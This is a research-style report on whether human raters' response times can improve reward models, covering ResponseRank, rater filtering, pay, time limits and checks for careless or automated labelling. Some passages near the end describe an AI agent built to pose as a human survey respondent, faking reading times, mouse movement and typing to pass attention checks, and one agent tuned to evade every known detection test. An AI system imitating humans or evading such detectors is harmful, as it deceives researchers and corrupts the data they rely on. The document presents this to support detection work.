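When several labels belong to the same pair, the total loss is smallest when g equals the sum of the choices divided by the sum of the times. For example, if nine of ten raters choose A and one chooses B, the choices add up to 8, and if their times add up to 5, the best estimate is 8/5 = 1.6. With a equal to 1, the choices alone would give about 1.1. Including the times raises the estimate because the raters answered quickly. When every pair has only one label, the model can still combine information from pairs with similar features.

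### A loss that tolerates errors in predicted times

A developer can also train a model to predict how long each pair takes on average and use its predictions to estimate preference strength, but errors in the predicted times carry over to the estimates. If μ is 2 and the true mean time is 0.48, but the model predicts 0.40, dividing the mean choice of 0.96 by 0.40 gives an estimate of about 2.4, which is about 20% too high.

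Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that is much less sensitive to such mistakes:

(choice − (actual time − predicted time) × first estimate − new estimate × predicted time)²

The first estimate can be a rough one based on choices alone. The middle term corrects for the gap between the actual and predicted times. After training on many labels, the remaining error is

error of the first estimate × (1 − true mean time / predicted mean time)

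If the first estimate was 1.8 instead of 2, the new estimate in this example is about 2.04. Its error is 2%, although the predicted time was 17% too low and the first estimate was 10% too low. If either had been exactly right, the new estimate would have had no error. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

Sawarni and colleagues proved that, when rewards depend linearly on features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as preferences become stronger, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. They also proved that in more general reward models, including neural networks, errors in the predicted response times have a small, second-order effect.

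The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons of AI-generated images. For Pick-a-Pic, they used the real images but simulated the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion process, treating an existing reward model's scores as people's true preferences. The method predicted these scores better than training on choices alone did. This shows that the method can train a reward model on complicated inputs, but not that people's actual response times would help.

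The loss protects against errors in the predicted mean times, but it still relies on a link between time and preference strength. Response time also includes a delay in which the rater takes in the options before weighing them. Sawarni and colleagues treat this delay as known in their main analysis. This is more plausible for images than for text, where they note that the delay may depend on what people have to read. Li and colleagues found that not knowing the delay made little difference, but they assumed that each person's delay was the same for every pair.

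When raters compare AI answers, variation in reading time could hide the differences in decision time that these methods use. Two 300-word answers take about 150 seconds to read, so a 10% difference in reading time between two such pairs is 15 seconds. In the example where an indifferent rater needs a minute to decide, the difference in decision time between μ = 2 and μ = 3 is only 9 seconds.

### Averaging over raters who disagree

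Most of these methods assume that all the labels reflect the same preferences. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider anonymous raters with different tastes, each of whom may give only one label. They want to estimate the average preference strength, so that a strong preference counts for more than a weak one.

A reward model fitted only to choices can favour the wrong answer. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A with a strength of 1, and 30% prefer B with a strength of 3. The average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. But about 62% of the labels will favour A, and the model will estimate a strength of +0.24. Collecting more labels won't correct this. Dividing the mean choice by the mean response time gives +0.37, which still favours A.

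Echenique and colleagues proved that a different calculation gives the right average. Each label counts as a positive or negative number whose size depends on the response time. They found the only smooth weighting for which a rater's labels average out to that rater's preference strength, whatever the strength is. With thresholds at 1 and −1, the weights are roughly as follows:

| Response time | Weight of the label |
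|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 0.16 |

These weights could cause serious problems in real labelling data, because the fastest labels count most. If one unit of time is a minute, a label given after 6 seconds counts almost 60 times as much as one given after a minute. When the rater is comparing two 300-word answers, the 6-second label is probably a guess. The method also estimates the threshold from the average of exp(−λ × time) with a large λ, which depends mostly on the fastest times. A few careless raters could therefore distort both the threshold and the weights.

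The main proof also requires all raters to have the same threshold, meaning that they are equally cautious. Otherwise, hasty raters appear to have stronger preferences than they really do. For example, a rater with a preference strength of 1 and thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5 takes 0.23 units of time on average. A rater with thresholds at 1 and −1 would need a preference strength of 4.3 to answer as fast. The method would give the hasty rater far more influence on the average than their preference warrants. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time, and discuss possible adjustments.

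Response times might also help a reward model adapt to new groups of people. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, a model given only a few choices from a new type of person cannot always infer that person's preferences, but adding response times solves this problem. The argument again assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model. It also relies on averaging the answers of several raters with the same preferences, so a developer would first have to know which raters to group together.

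### Tests on laboratory choices

Human data give these methods more modest support. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan used an experiment in which 100 people chose between a smaller sum of money now and $10 later. They trained a separate model on each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The models mispredicted 6.3% of these choices when they used response times and 7.5% when they did not, a difference of about half a choice per person.

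The model also estimated that almost 90% of participants were more patient, discounting later money less, when it used response times. Adding response times to a reward model may likewise change its estimates of people's preferences, not just the precision of those estimates.

In their 2026 study, Echenique and colleagues used the same experiment to test their method for anonymous raters. They pooled 13,793 choices from 98 people and tried to estimate the average preferences from random samples, without knowing who had made each choice. They compared the estimates with the average of 98 separate models, each fitted to one person's choices. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that the relative weights of money and delay are exactly the same. With 5,000 choices, the similarity was 0.998 when they used response times and about 0.994 when they didn't. Response times clearly helped,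 but both estimates were very close to the average.

A model with two weights can describe choices between two sums of money well, but more complicated options can call for more detailed records. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to compare mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each feature. Their method uses response time to estimate how different the two contracts seem to the person, and viewing times to estimate how important each feature is. They report that combining both measures with the choices gave models that better matched people's preferences.

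The time spent viewing each feature can distinguish between people with the same total response time. One customer might spend 20 seconds comparing the prices of two contracts, while another spends 20 seconds comparing the data limits. They probably care about different things. The method assumes that response time and viewing times are unrelated once we know the person's preferences. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because looking at any feature for longer also lengthens the response time.

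### Learning from the order of response times

Methods based on the drift-diffusion model use the actual response times, while ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only their order. ResponseRank compares times only within groups of similar answers, called strata, such as one rater's answers to texts of similar length. A slow reader's times are then ranked only against that reader's other times.

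Suppose a rater makes one choice in 12 seconds and another in 23. The reward model predicts a gap for each, equal to the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. ResponseRank puts the 12-second choice first, the 23-second choice second and an artificial item with a gap of zero last. It then trains the reward model to make this order as probable as possible:

P(order) = exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1)

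Here s₁ is the gap for the faster choice and s₂ the gap for the slower one. If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, the observed order has a probability of 42%. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 17%, so training favours a wider gap for the faster choice. The artificial item pushes both gaps above zero, so the reward model also learns which answers the rater chose. For a rater with only one choice, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

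Using only the order of response times limits the effect of extreme values. In this example, a ten-minute break puts a choice last in its group, just as a 24-second response would have, but the method still treats the interrupted choice as the weakest preference.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices. In each of 100 data sets, the reward model learned from 50 comparisons and predicted 200 new ones. The comparisons belonged to five strata, and they multiplied the response times in each stratum by a different random factor to imitate fast and slow raters. The table shows the share of new choices that the models predicted correctly.

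| Simulated data | Choices only | Times within strata | Times pooled across strata | Times shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion choices and times | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

When it compared response times within strata, ResponseRank matched the standard model, which was trained only on choices, with 61–83% as much data. It also estimated the sizes of the score gaps better, as measured by the correlation between the true and predicted gaps, ignoring which answer scored higher. This correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.56 in the drift-diffusion data and from 0.53 to 0.67 or 0.68 in the other two data sets.

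Pooling response times across strata gave worse predictions than ignoring them, because a slow rater's strong preference could look weaker than a fast rater's slight one. Shuffled times gave even worse predictions. A developer who is unsure whether response times reflect preference strength therefore takes a risk by training on them.

The gain was smallest in the drift-diffusion data, although most arguments for using response times are based on that model. Response times in this model vary widely even when the rater's preference doesn't change. When μ is 2 and a is 1, for instance, the mean time is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.32. Averages over many answers can reveal the preference strength, but a single response time predicts it poorly.

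### Real response times on AI answers

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on people's judgments of AI output using MultiPref, a public dataset with 10,461 pairs of AI answers to 5,323 prompts. Four of the 227 raters labeled each pair, two with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. The dataset records how long each rater spent on a pair and whether the rater's preference was clear or slight.

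The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They removed very long answers and set aside 2,000 pairs for testing. For each remaining pair, they drew one of the four labels at random, because developers often collect only one label per pair. They repeated the training 30 times with different random splits.

They then compared the standard model with four versions of ResponseRank. One ordered choices by response time within groups of pairs that had the same rater and similar text lengths. The other three ordered them randomly, by the raters' stated strength of preference, or by agreement among the four raters. They tested all five models on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, two public tests of how well reward models judge answers to new prompts.

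| Training signal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only (standard model) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Choices and response times | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Choices and a random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Choices and stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Choices and rater agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |

On RewardBench 2, the reward model trained with response times did no better than one trained with a random order, and both scored about five points below the standard model. The half-point gap between them is well within the margin of error. Using finer or coarser length groups, or none at all, made little difference.

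On the MultiPref pairs set aside for testing, the version with response times predicted 72.4% of the majority choices, compared with 70.9% for the standard model. The control version, which used a random order, reached 72.2%, so almost all of the improvement must have come from something other than the response times. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the ranking loss keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. The standard model reached 74.2% when they trained it for two passes through the data instead of three.

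The better results with rater agreement show that ResponseRank can benefit from a good signal of preference strength. With this signal, it matched the standard model's score on RewardBench 2 using about 30% fewer pairs. But the agreement score uses all four labels for each pair, while the standard model learns from only one, so collecting the extra labels to save pairs would not reduce the cost of labelling.

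Even using the raters' own statements of preference strength improved on the standard model by only 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, which was not statistically significant. One reason is that the method has to pair choices of different strengths from the same rater, and a third of the choices had no suitable partner. Still, the small gain suggests that response times would have to measure preference strength very well to be worth using in this way.

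Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether better reward models lead to better AI systems in simulated tasks, such as making a robot walk or merging a car into traffic. They measured preference strength by the true difference in performance rather than by response times. When this measure was exact, systems trained with ResponseRank ended with higher scores in three of the four tasks, but each setting had only five runs and the differences often fell within the margin of error. The researchers did not use the MultiPref reward models to train a language model.

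### Why response times did not help

Within a typical rater's answers, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with consensus, the measure of agreement among the four raters. Raters were thus slightly faster on pairs where they agreed more. When Kaufmann and colleagues also compared only texts of similar length, the correlation with consensus shrank to −0.05.

A correlation of −0.08 between response time and consensus is weak. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, guessing that the faster of two choices by the same rater was the one with more consensus would be right about 53% of the time, which is barely better than chance. ResponseRank relied on this kind of guess because the researchers had limited its time-based rankings to two choices each.

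Part of this small correlation came from text length, because raters agreed slightly less about longer texts and took longer to judge them. A reward model trained on unadjusted times may therefore learn wide gaps between short answers and narrow gaps between long ones, regardless of what the raters preferred.

Kaufmann and colleagues favour the explanation that the recorded times included more than the choice. Raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge how helpful, truthful and harmless the answers were, and justify their decisions. The time spent on these extra tasks could have hidden a link between quick choices and strong preferences.

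If the extra questions had only added random noise, the underlying correlation between response time and consensus would still be fairly weak. Such noise weakens all correlations with response time by the same factor. The correlation with text length is 0.47 and could have been at most 1 without the noise, so the factor is at least 0.47. The correlation with consensus could therefore have been at most about 0.08/0.47, or 0.17.

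The extra questions could have made the recorded times even less informative if the time spent on them depended on the rater's preference. A rater who clearly prefers A might choose it in 20 seconds and then spend a minute explaining why, while a rater who sees little difference might take a minute to choose and 20 seconds to write one line. Both would have a total time of 80 seconds. It is impossible to tell from the dataset whether this happened often, because it includes only one time for the whole task.

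A developer could test the explanation by recording the time of the rater's choice separately from the time the rater finishes the other questions. A stronger test would randomly assign raters either to make only the choice or to answer the extra questions as well. If response times still predicted preference strength no better than chance among raters who made only the choice, the extra questions would not be the reason. Interruptions, careless answers and variation in reading time could also hide a link between response time and preference strength.

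Consensus is also an imperfect measure of how strongly one rater prefers an answer. Four raters may all slightly prefer the same answer, or one may strongly prefer a poem because it rhymes while the other three prefer the version that doesn't. That one rater's quick choice would be a good sign of their own strong preference, even though the others disagreed. Comparing each response time with the preference strength that the same rater stated would be a more direct test, although stated strength is also unreliable.

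The training also left out ties, which made up 26% of the labels. Ties are the clearest cases of near-indifference, so excluding them removed many of the weakest preferences that response times might have helped to identify.

### What the link with text length shows about reading

Response time correlates with text length at 0.47, as we would expect if raters spent time reading. This fits the interpretation that longer response times reflect more care. Text length accounts for about 22% of the variation in response time within a typical rater's answers, far more than consensus does. Response time therefore looks more promising here as a measure of exposure than as a measure of preference strength.

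But a correlation with length does not show that raters read the whole text. Consider two imaginary raters who both read at Brysbaert's average rate and judge pairs of different lengths:

| Length of the pair | Rater who reads everything | Rater who reads one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 50 s | 10 s |
| 400 words | 101 s | 20 s |
| 600 words | 151 s | 30 s |

Time correlates perfectly with length for both raters, although one of them skips 80% of every text. The number of extra seconds per extra word is more informative, because the correlation measures how consistently time rises with length but not by how much. Each additional 100 words should add about 25 seconds for a rater who reads everything at the average rate, but they add only 5 seconds for the rater who reads one-fifth of the text.

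Even this number would be hard to interpret in MultiPref. Raters may need more time to rate the truthfulness of longer answers and to justify their judgments, so a rater who reads only half of each text could still spend an extra 25 seconds on every additional 100 words. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that adjusting for length may have made so little difference because raters skim or skip parts of longer texts.

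The researchers also suggest that some of the fastest raters may have given poor labels. When they ranked all response times together, without separating raters, the reward model did worse on the MultiPref test pairs than with a random order. One possible explanation is that the method treated careless raters' quick answers as strong preferences. Another is that it treated preferences about long texts as weak because the texts took longer to read. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer would need evidence about the quality of the fast labels, such as raters' answers to questions about the text or their labels for pairs in which one answer contains a known error.

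## What changes when raters are timed, paid or filtered by speed

If a developer uses response time to decide which labels count, a badly chosen cut-off can do more harm than the careless labels it removes. Suppose 20% of labels come from skimmers, who answer after 5 seconds and are right half the time. Another 40% come from careful raters judging easy pairs, who take 10 seconds and are right 95% of the time. The remaining 40% come from careful raters judging hard pairs, who take 60 seconds and are right 70% of the time.

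| Rule | Share of labels kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 76% |
| Drop labels under 15 seconds | 40% | 70% |
| Drop labels under 7 seconds | 80% | 82.5% |
| Weight each label by its time | 100% | 73% |
| Weight each label by 1/time | 100% | 72% |

The 15-second rule removes all of the skimmers' labels, but also every careful label on an easy pair. Overall accuracy falls partly because the developer is left with labels only for hard pairs. Accuracy on those pairs rises from 66% to 70% if the skimmers judged equal numbers of easy and hard pairs.

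Weighting labels by response time makes them worse, whether slow or fast labels count more. If labels count in proportion to their time, those on hard pairs make up 83% of the total weight. If fast labels count more, a skimmer's label counts twelve times as much as a careful label on a hard pair.

The 7-second rule works in the example because every skimmer is faster than the fastest careful rater. When the two groups' times overlap, as they often do on tests, any cut-off will miss some skimmers or remove some careful raters.

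### Interruptions and unpaid work

If a rater leaves a tab open for three minutes and then judges the pair in 12 seconds, the recorded time is 192 seconds. The label passes any reasonable minimum time, and if labels are weighted by time, it counts 16 times as much as the same judgment without the interruption.

A crowd worker's response time can include time spent looking for the next task while the current one is open. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used a browser plug-in to record how 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers spent their time while completing 40,903 tasks. The workers spent about a third of their day on unpaid activities such as finding good tasks, messaging the people who had posted them and managing payments.

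A developer who subtracts the time raters spend after switching away from the labelling page will also subtract time spent on useful searches on other websites. Recording time on the page and time away from it separately is safer, but neither figure accounts for a phone call that a rater takes with the page open.

### Whose labels a filter removes

A maximum labelling time excludes people who need longer to read the same text. Someone who reads English as a second language at 150 words a minute needs four minutes for two 300-word answers, while a reader at Brysbaert's average rate needs two and a half, so a three-minute limit would exclude only the first. Older raters, raters with dyslexia and raters who use screen readers may also need more time. A minimum time can exclude experts who finish quickly because they recognise an error in the second line.

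Filtering raters by speed can change which answer wins. Suppose 30% of raters read English as a second language, and 70% of them prefer the answer in plainer words, compared with 45% of the other raters. The plainer answer wins 52.5% of the labels. If a time limit removes two-thirds of the second-language readers and nobody else, its share falls to 48% and the other answer wins.

Suspicious respondents are also easy to misjudge. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how the researcher Litman investigated respondents who looked like automated programs and found that they were people in other countries who spoke little or no English and answered surveys for money. They would have passed a test of whether they were human, but a short language test might have screened them out.

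The best evidence on how much filtering raters can matter comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who filtered by consistency instead of speed. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to an AI model is. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

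A value near 1 means that the rater's scores on one theme vary as much as scores on a random mixture of requests. Raters below the median on this measure gave harm scores 13 points higher, on average, than those above it. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

In an analysis reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Using only the consistent half of the raters flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. If the analysis covered 150 requests, 17 flips would be 11% and the two counts together would be just under 19%. The headline figure may therefore combine both comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone flips about one verdict in nine.

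Even one in nine is a large change, and it isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores every request about self-harm near 95 will look consistent, because the scores barely vary within the theme. Another rater might give 20 to a request for help with recovery and 95 to a request for methods, and would look inconsistent because they distinguished between the two. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove some of the more discerning ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't yet know whether such filtering improves reward models.

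They also found that age, gender, income, politics and several psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. A developer might therefore see much the same mix of people before and after filtering, even though the verdicts had shifted by 13 points between the two halves. The developer would have to compare the verdicts to notice the change.

The study did not examine response times, so it doesn't show that a speed filter would flip as many labels. It does show that raters who fail a quality measure can lean in a different direction from the rest, not just add more noise. A speed filter would also remove more raters from one side if, for example, people who consider a request obviously harmless answer faster than people who worry about it.

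### Text length as a hidden criterion

Because response time rises with text length, as it did in the MultiPref data, a developer who gives slow labels more weight also gives more weight to labels on long texts.

Suppose half of the pairs contain 200 words and half contain 600, and raters read everything at the same speed. The briefer answer gets 60% of the labels on the short pairs, perhaps because the questions are simple, and 40% on the long pairs. When all labels count equally, the briefer answer gets half of them overall. If each label counts in proportion to the time it took, the long pairs count three times as much, and the briefer answer's share falls to 45%. The reward model could then learn a slight preference for length, although the raters had none overall.

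Giving fast labels more weight would reverse the bias. Comparing times only within strata, as ResponseRank does, reduces the bias in both cases. Dividing time by word count is simpler but less reliable, because raters who skip parts of long answers then look like fast readers.

### Waiting, rushing and pay

Raters who know the rule can change their times without changing how they judge. If the skimmers in the opening example wait until 8 seconds have passed, the 7-second rule removes no labels and accuracy returns to 76%. If they wait until 16 seconds to pass the 15-second rule and the careful raters don't change their timing, the rule removes only the careful raters' labels on easy pairs, and accuracy falls to 63%. If the careful raters also learn to wait, accuracy returns to 76%, but they waste five seconds on every easy pair.

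One way to make a speed check harder to evade is to keep it secret from raters. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), the news site 404 Media reports on internal documents for contractors who improve OpenAI's models. Some contractors check others' work for signs of AI use, including repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion. The instructions tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to reveal why they suspect someone, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

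Speed may stay useful as a warning sign for longer if raters don't know it is being checked. But a fast, honest rater who doesn't know why they were flagged can't easily defend their work, so the developer needs another way to find false alarms.

Payment per task rewards speed even without a rule about timing. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five labelling platforms from Colombia, said she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. At 25 cents, a rater who spends a minute on each comparison earns $15 an hour, while one who spends two and a half minutes reading both answers in full earns $6. A minimum time per task does little to change this incentive, because the rater can open another task while waiting.

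Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but raters may then work slowly, so companies set targets. According to *How is data work for AI counted*, published by the German political foundation FES, average handling time is one of the most widely used metrics in data work. A developer who pays by the hour but enforces a low average handling time brings back the pressure to hurry. Paying per comparison, with a higher rate for longer texts, would at least stop penalising raters for reading long answers, though they could still skip them.

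Pay and time rules can't stop raters who want to do harm. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Choosing at random can take a few seconds or as long as the contractor likes. Picking the worse answer requires reading both, so a saboteur's response times and scrolling could look like a careful rater's. If careful raters are right 90% of the time, a saboteur who judges as well as they do and then reverses the choice is right 10% of the time. Replacing a tenth of the careful labels lowers accuracy to 86% if the new labels are random and to 82% if they are reversed.

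### Time limits

Some companies limit how long raters may take. The best available evidence on how these limits affect people who rate AI answers is testimony from the workers. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews, conducted by a trade union and the advocacy group TechEquity. More than half of those who receive an average estimated time for a task felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly receive tasks without adequate training for them.

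The sample is small, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The workers reported what they felt, and nobody measured how their accuracy changed with more time, though the workers know better than anyone whether they finished reading.

Earlier accounts are similar. In 2023, raters of Google's chatbot Bard told Bloomberg that they sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. OnLabor (2023), a blog on labour law, reported that some were rating answers about medicine doses and state laws without enough time to check them. AllMind AI, summarising a later news report on Google's raters, says the time per task fell from 30 minutes to as little as 10.

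A 500-word answer takes about 126 seconds to read at the average rate of 238 words per minute. With a three-minute limit, a rater has 54 seconds left to check its claims, which might be enough for one search. A single limit for all tasks restricts raters more on long texts than on short ones. If a rater has one minute to compare two 300-word answers and starts with answer A, on the left, they will read 238 words of A and none of B. If most raters start on the left, most will miss the same material.

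Time limits also make response times harder to interpret. If the limit is 60 seconds, a rater who needed 65 seconds and one who needed five minutes will both record about 60. The developer can't distinguish moderately slow judgments from very slow ones, or tell who finished.

A developer can set the time limit by the length of the text, add time for checking, and let raters mark a comparison as unfinished. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend setting realistic time expectations, paying raters in a way that doesn't penalise deliberation, and reviewing unusually fast labels instead of removing them automatically. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that a rater who runs out of time doesn't have to invent a preference.

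### Whether strain changes preferences

Tight time limits and distressing material might change what raters prefer as well as how much they read. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose this hypothesis and describe how to test it. They predict that raters under sustained strain will increasingly favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on preference data, and most evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content.

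Their model is simple. If p is the share of raters who would choose answer A without strain, f is the fraction of labels that raters give under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the chance of choosing A, then

observed share = p + f × δ

If half of all raters would normally choose A, and strain raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points in 20% of the labels, then 53% of the labels favour A. A reward model fitted to this pair would score A 0.12 higher than B. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the difference. During this training, developers usually penalise the AI system for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of producing A over B by exp(0.12/λ), which is a factor of 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

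Adding raters who work under the same conditions does not remove the shift, and it may not add much precision. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1. Their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare AI answers.

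In this audit, timestamps can show how long a session lasted and how much time passed between judgments, but not how carefully a rater read one pair. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest combining them with the share of distressing prompts that a rater has recently seen, then checking whether the rater's preferences drift. Stable preferences, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. If preferences do drift, a speed filter might not remove the effect, because fast and slow raters can be under the same strain.

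### AI tools and automated raters

A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The label then records the chatbot's preference, and the response time measures how long the copying took. Three contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that the rules forbid AI use, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

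Very fast work is a plausible sign of AI use when the task requires a written critique, since few people can read 600 words and type a paragraph in 40 seconds. When the task is a one-click choice, speed is a poor sign of AI use because a person who skims can be just as fast. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's critique and waits before submitting it will not look fast.

Copying and pasting leave a more direct record. In a pilot for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have moved their own text or looked up a word, so the figure does not measure how many used AI. The log also misses anyone who photographs the screen or retypes the text.

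Automated respondents can also imitate human response times. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys as an invented person with a specified age, income and education. It simulates reading times to suit the person's education, moves the mouse like a human and types answers one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. A developer who screened respondents by time, mouse movements and attention checks would probably have accepted it.

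Other tests detect AI agents better. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents, participants from seven online platforms, and 211 people they watched complete the survey in person. They kept the five that many agents but few people failed. These five caught every agent that ran unaided on an extended version of Westwood's instructions.

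The most effective test examined typing. It flagged unusually fast or evenly paced typing, too few keystrokes, and pasting patterns that people don't normally produce. None of the people tested in person failed it. A detailed typing record therefore provided information that total time could not, but it only works for written answers, not for choices made with one click.

A speed filter could also be tested on an in-person group like Zhang and colleagues'. In that group, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% in a sample from Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people on every platform, about 39% of the flagged respondents on Prolific would be human, but only 4% of those on Mechanical Turk. The real shares are uncertain, partly because people who paste text or look up answers may also fail. Still,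 a filter that is fair in one group of raters can be unfair in another, where many of the respondents it removes are people.

One agent escaped detection after its designer, who knew all the tests, refined it against them. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, so a minimum completion time would not have excluded it, but a maximum might have. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1.

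That cost is less of a barrier in better-paid work. Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI, lists tasks for experts at $30 to $50 an hour, according to Dawn. At those rates, 22.5 minutes of work would pay between $11 and $19. An agent for expert tasks might cost more to run, but developers can't assume automated work will always lose money.

Researchers disagree about how common such agents are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and confuse several different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded chatbots had not yet done so. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the study rigorous. Prolific, which has an interest in the answer, employs or has employed as advisers some of the people behind both analyses. Prolific's 6% figure, which did not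 differ significantly from the in-person group's, gives their view some independent support, but the 41% for Mechanical Turk shows that it doesn't hold everywhere.

### Planted errors and questions about content

To check more directly whether raters read the material, developers can add pairs in which one answer contains a known mistake and record whether raters choose the other answer. If raters must get at least eight of ten such pairs right, a careful rater who is right on 90% of them will pass 93% of the time, and someone who clicks at random will pass 5% of the time. Adding ten of these pairs to 200 ordinary ones raises the cost by 5%.

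Finding the error must require reading, but not expertise the rater lacks. A wrong dose in the last paragraph tests reading if the instructions state the correct dose; otherwise it tests medical knowledge. Raters who exchange tips may also learn to recognise the planted pairs, so the developer has to keep writing new ones. These checks mainly catch careless people. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed them to detect inattention and misunderstanding, and that language models can follow complicated instructions.

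Another way to check whether raters have read the material is to ask them about its content. 404 Media's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors for OpenAI read a user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and only then rate and criticise the model's answers. The summary gives a reviewer some evidence that the contractor understood the request, but not that they read the answers. Checking that would take comprehension questions like those de Langis and colleagues suggest.

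If a summary takes 30 seconds, it costs 12.5 cents at the $15 median hourly wage in the union's survey. That is $1,250 for 10,000 labels, or $125 if the software requests a summary for a random tenth of them. Someone also has to read the summaries. If raters know which pairs come with a summary request, they may read those pairs more carefully. Leaving the requests unannounced prevents this only until a rater receives the first one.

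### Repeated items

A third check is whether raters make the same choice when shown the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 68% of their choices after three days. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties and assume that each person has a stable preference within every pair, and that each judgment matches it with a fixed probability, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 80%. For the slight preferences, it is about 71%.

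Low agreement on repeated items can mean carelessness, but we would also expect it from careful people who find two answers about equally good. Repetition is therefore a much weaker test of one rater than planted errors are. Ghafouri and colleagues advise using 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. The table shows how often two kinds of rater would pass with 15 repeats.

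| Check | Random clicking | Comparison rater |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 planted errors | 5% pass | 93% pass (right 90% of the time) |
| At least 9 of 15 repeated choices the same | 30% pass | 83% pass (repeats 68% of choices) |

Nearly a third of raters who click at random would pass the repetition test, and one in six raters with ordinary consistency would fail it. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass every time without reading either. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that someone can apply a mistaken idea of "helpful" with perfect consistency.

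Repeated items are more useful for judging the pairs and the dataset than for judging individual raters. If many raters choose differently when they see a pair again, the developer can treat the preference as weak without faulting the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But for a rater with only 200 comparisons, 5% gives ten repeats, which is fewer than Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

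### Opening sources

When AI answers cite sources, the rating software can record whether the rater opened them. Unlike total time, this measures exposure to a particular piece of evidence. For example, if an answer relies on a court ruling, the developer can see whether the rater opened the ruling before choosing that answer.

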